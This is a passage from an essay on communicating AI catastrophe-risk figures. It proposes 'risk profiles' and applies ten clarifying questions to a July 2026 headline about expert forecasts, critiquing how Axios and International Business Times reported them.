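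The closest evidence comes from experts and is mixed. Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method exposed their panel's deepest disagreements rather than resolving them. They suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate a dispute together, might do better. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023, the two sides could summarise each other's case well and still hardly changed their estimates. A risk profile would probably also help people understand their opponents without changing their estimates much. That would be worthwhile in a debate where people often don't know what their opponents mean by "doom".

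Researchers could cheaply test whether risk profiles help readers understand an estimate. They could give half the participants a news story with only a percentage and the other half the same story with a short profile, then ask what the figure covers, by when and under what assumptions. A study with about 800 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of correct answers from 40% to 50%. Testing whether profiles help legislators make better decisions would be much harder, because there are few legislators and people disagree about which decisions are better.

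### Questions to ask of any AI risk figure

Journalists and legislators can ask for the most important fields of a risk profile themselves, without waiting for one. The table applies ten questions to a headline of 29 July 2026, in which International Business Times reported that one in five scientists "Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities".

| Question | Answer for this headline |
|---|---|
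| What would have to happen? | Dangerous AI capabilities would have to cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm. The headline mentions only the capabilities. |
| By when? | September 2030. The headline gives no date. |
| Is the figure a probability or a share of people? | An average probability of 21.5%, not a share of scientists. |
| What does it assume? | That governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. With "pragmatic" safeguards, the figure is 12%. |
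| Who answered? | The 120 of the study's 272 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk. They were volunteers who specialise in AI risk. |
| How much did they disagree? | Sharply. The published interval of 16.9% to 26.4% doesn't measure this. |
| What is the evidence? | Expert judgement. There is no record of past catastrophes of this kind to count. |
| What do other methods give? | LEAP's experts gave about 15% by 2031 for at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and 0.3% by 2030 for the death of a tenth of humanity. |
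| Who paid, and who had a stake? | Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid and reviewed the design, but did not influence the data or analysis. Some panellists may work for organisations with an interest in AI. |
| What could reduce the risk? | The study did not ask which safeguards work or what they cost. |

The article's subheading gives the full definition of a catastrophe, so a careful reader could have answered the first question. But the opening sentence leaves out the financial threshold and mentions only harm to humanity or a million deaths.

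Some of the confusion began with an Axios story published two days earlier, which International Business Times cited. Axios opened by reporting a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire "dangerous weapons capabilities" or do enough harm to kill millions. That sentence merges two of the study's 24 risks and omits the financial threshold, which appears later in the story. It also places the danger in "the next five years", although the experts' five-year period began in September 2025 and had only about four years and two months left. Later, Axios reported that the chances stayed above 10% even with safeguards, which is true of only three of the five risks it lists. A journalist who takes a figure from another news story should check it against the study.

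An accurate headline could read "AI Risk Experts See One-in-Five Chance of Catastrophe From Dangerous Capabilities by 2030, on Average," which is one word shorter than the original. The first sentence of the story would have to explain that a $100 billion loss with no deaths also counts as a catastrophe. The study can't show how much of the 21.5% comes from the harm a particular bill is meant to prevent, which a legislator would need to know before using the figure to support that bill.
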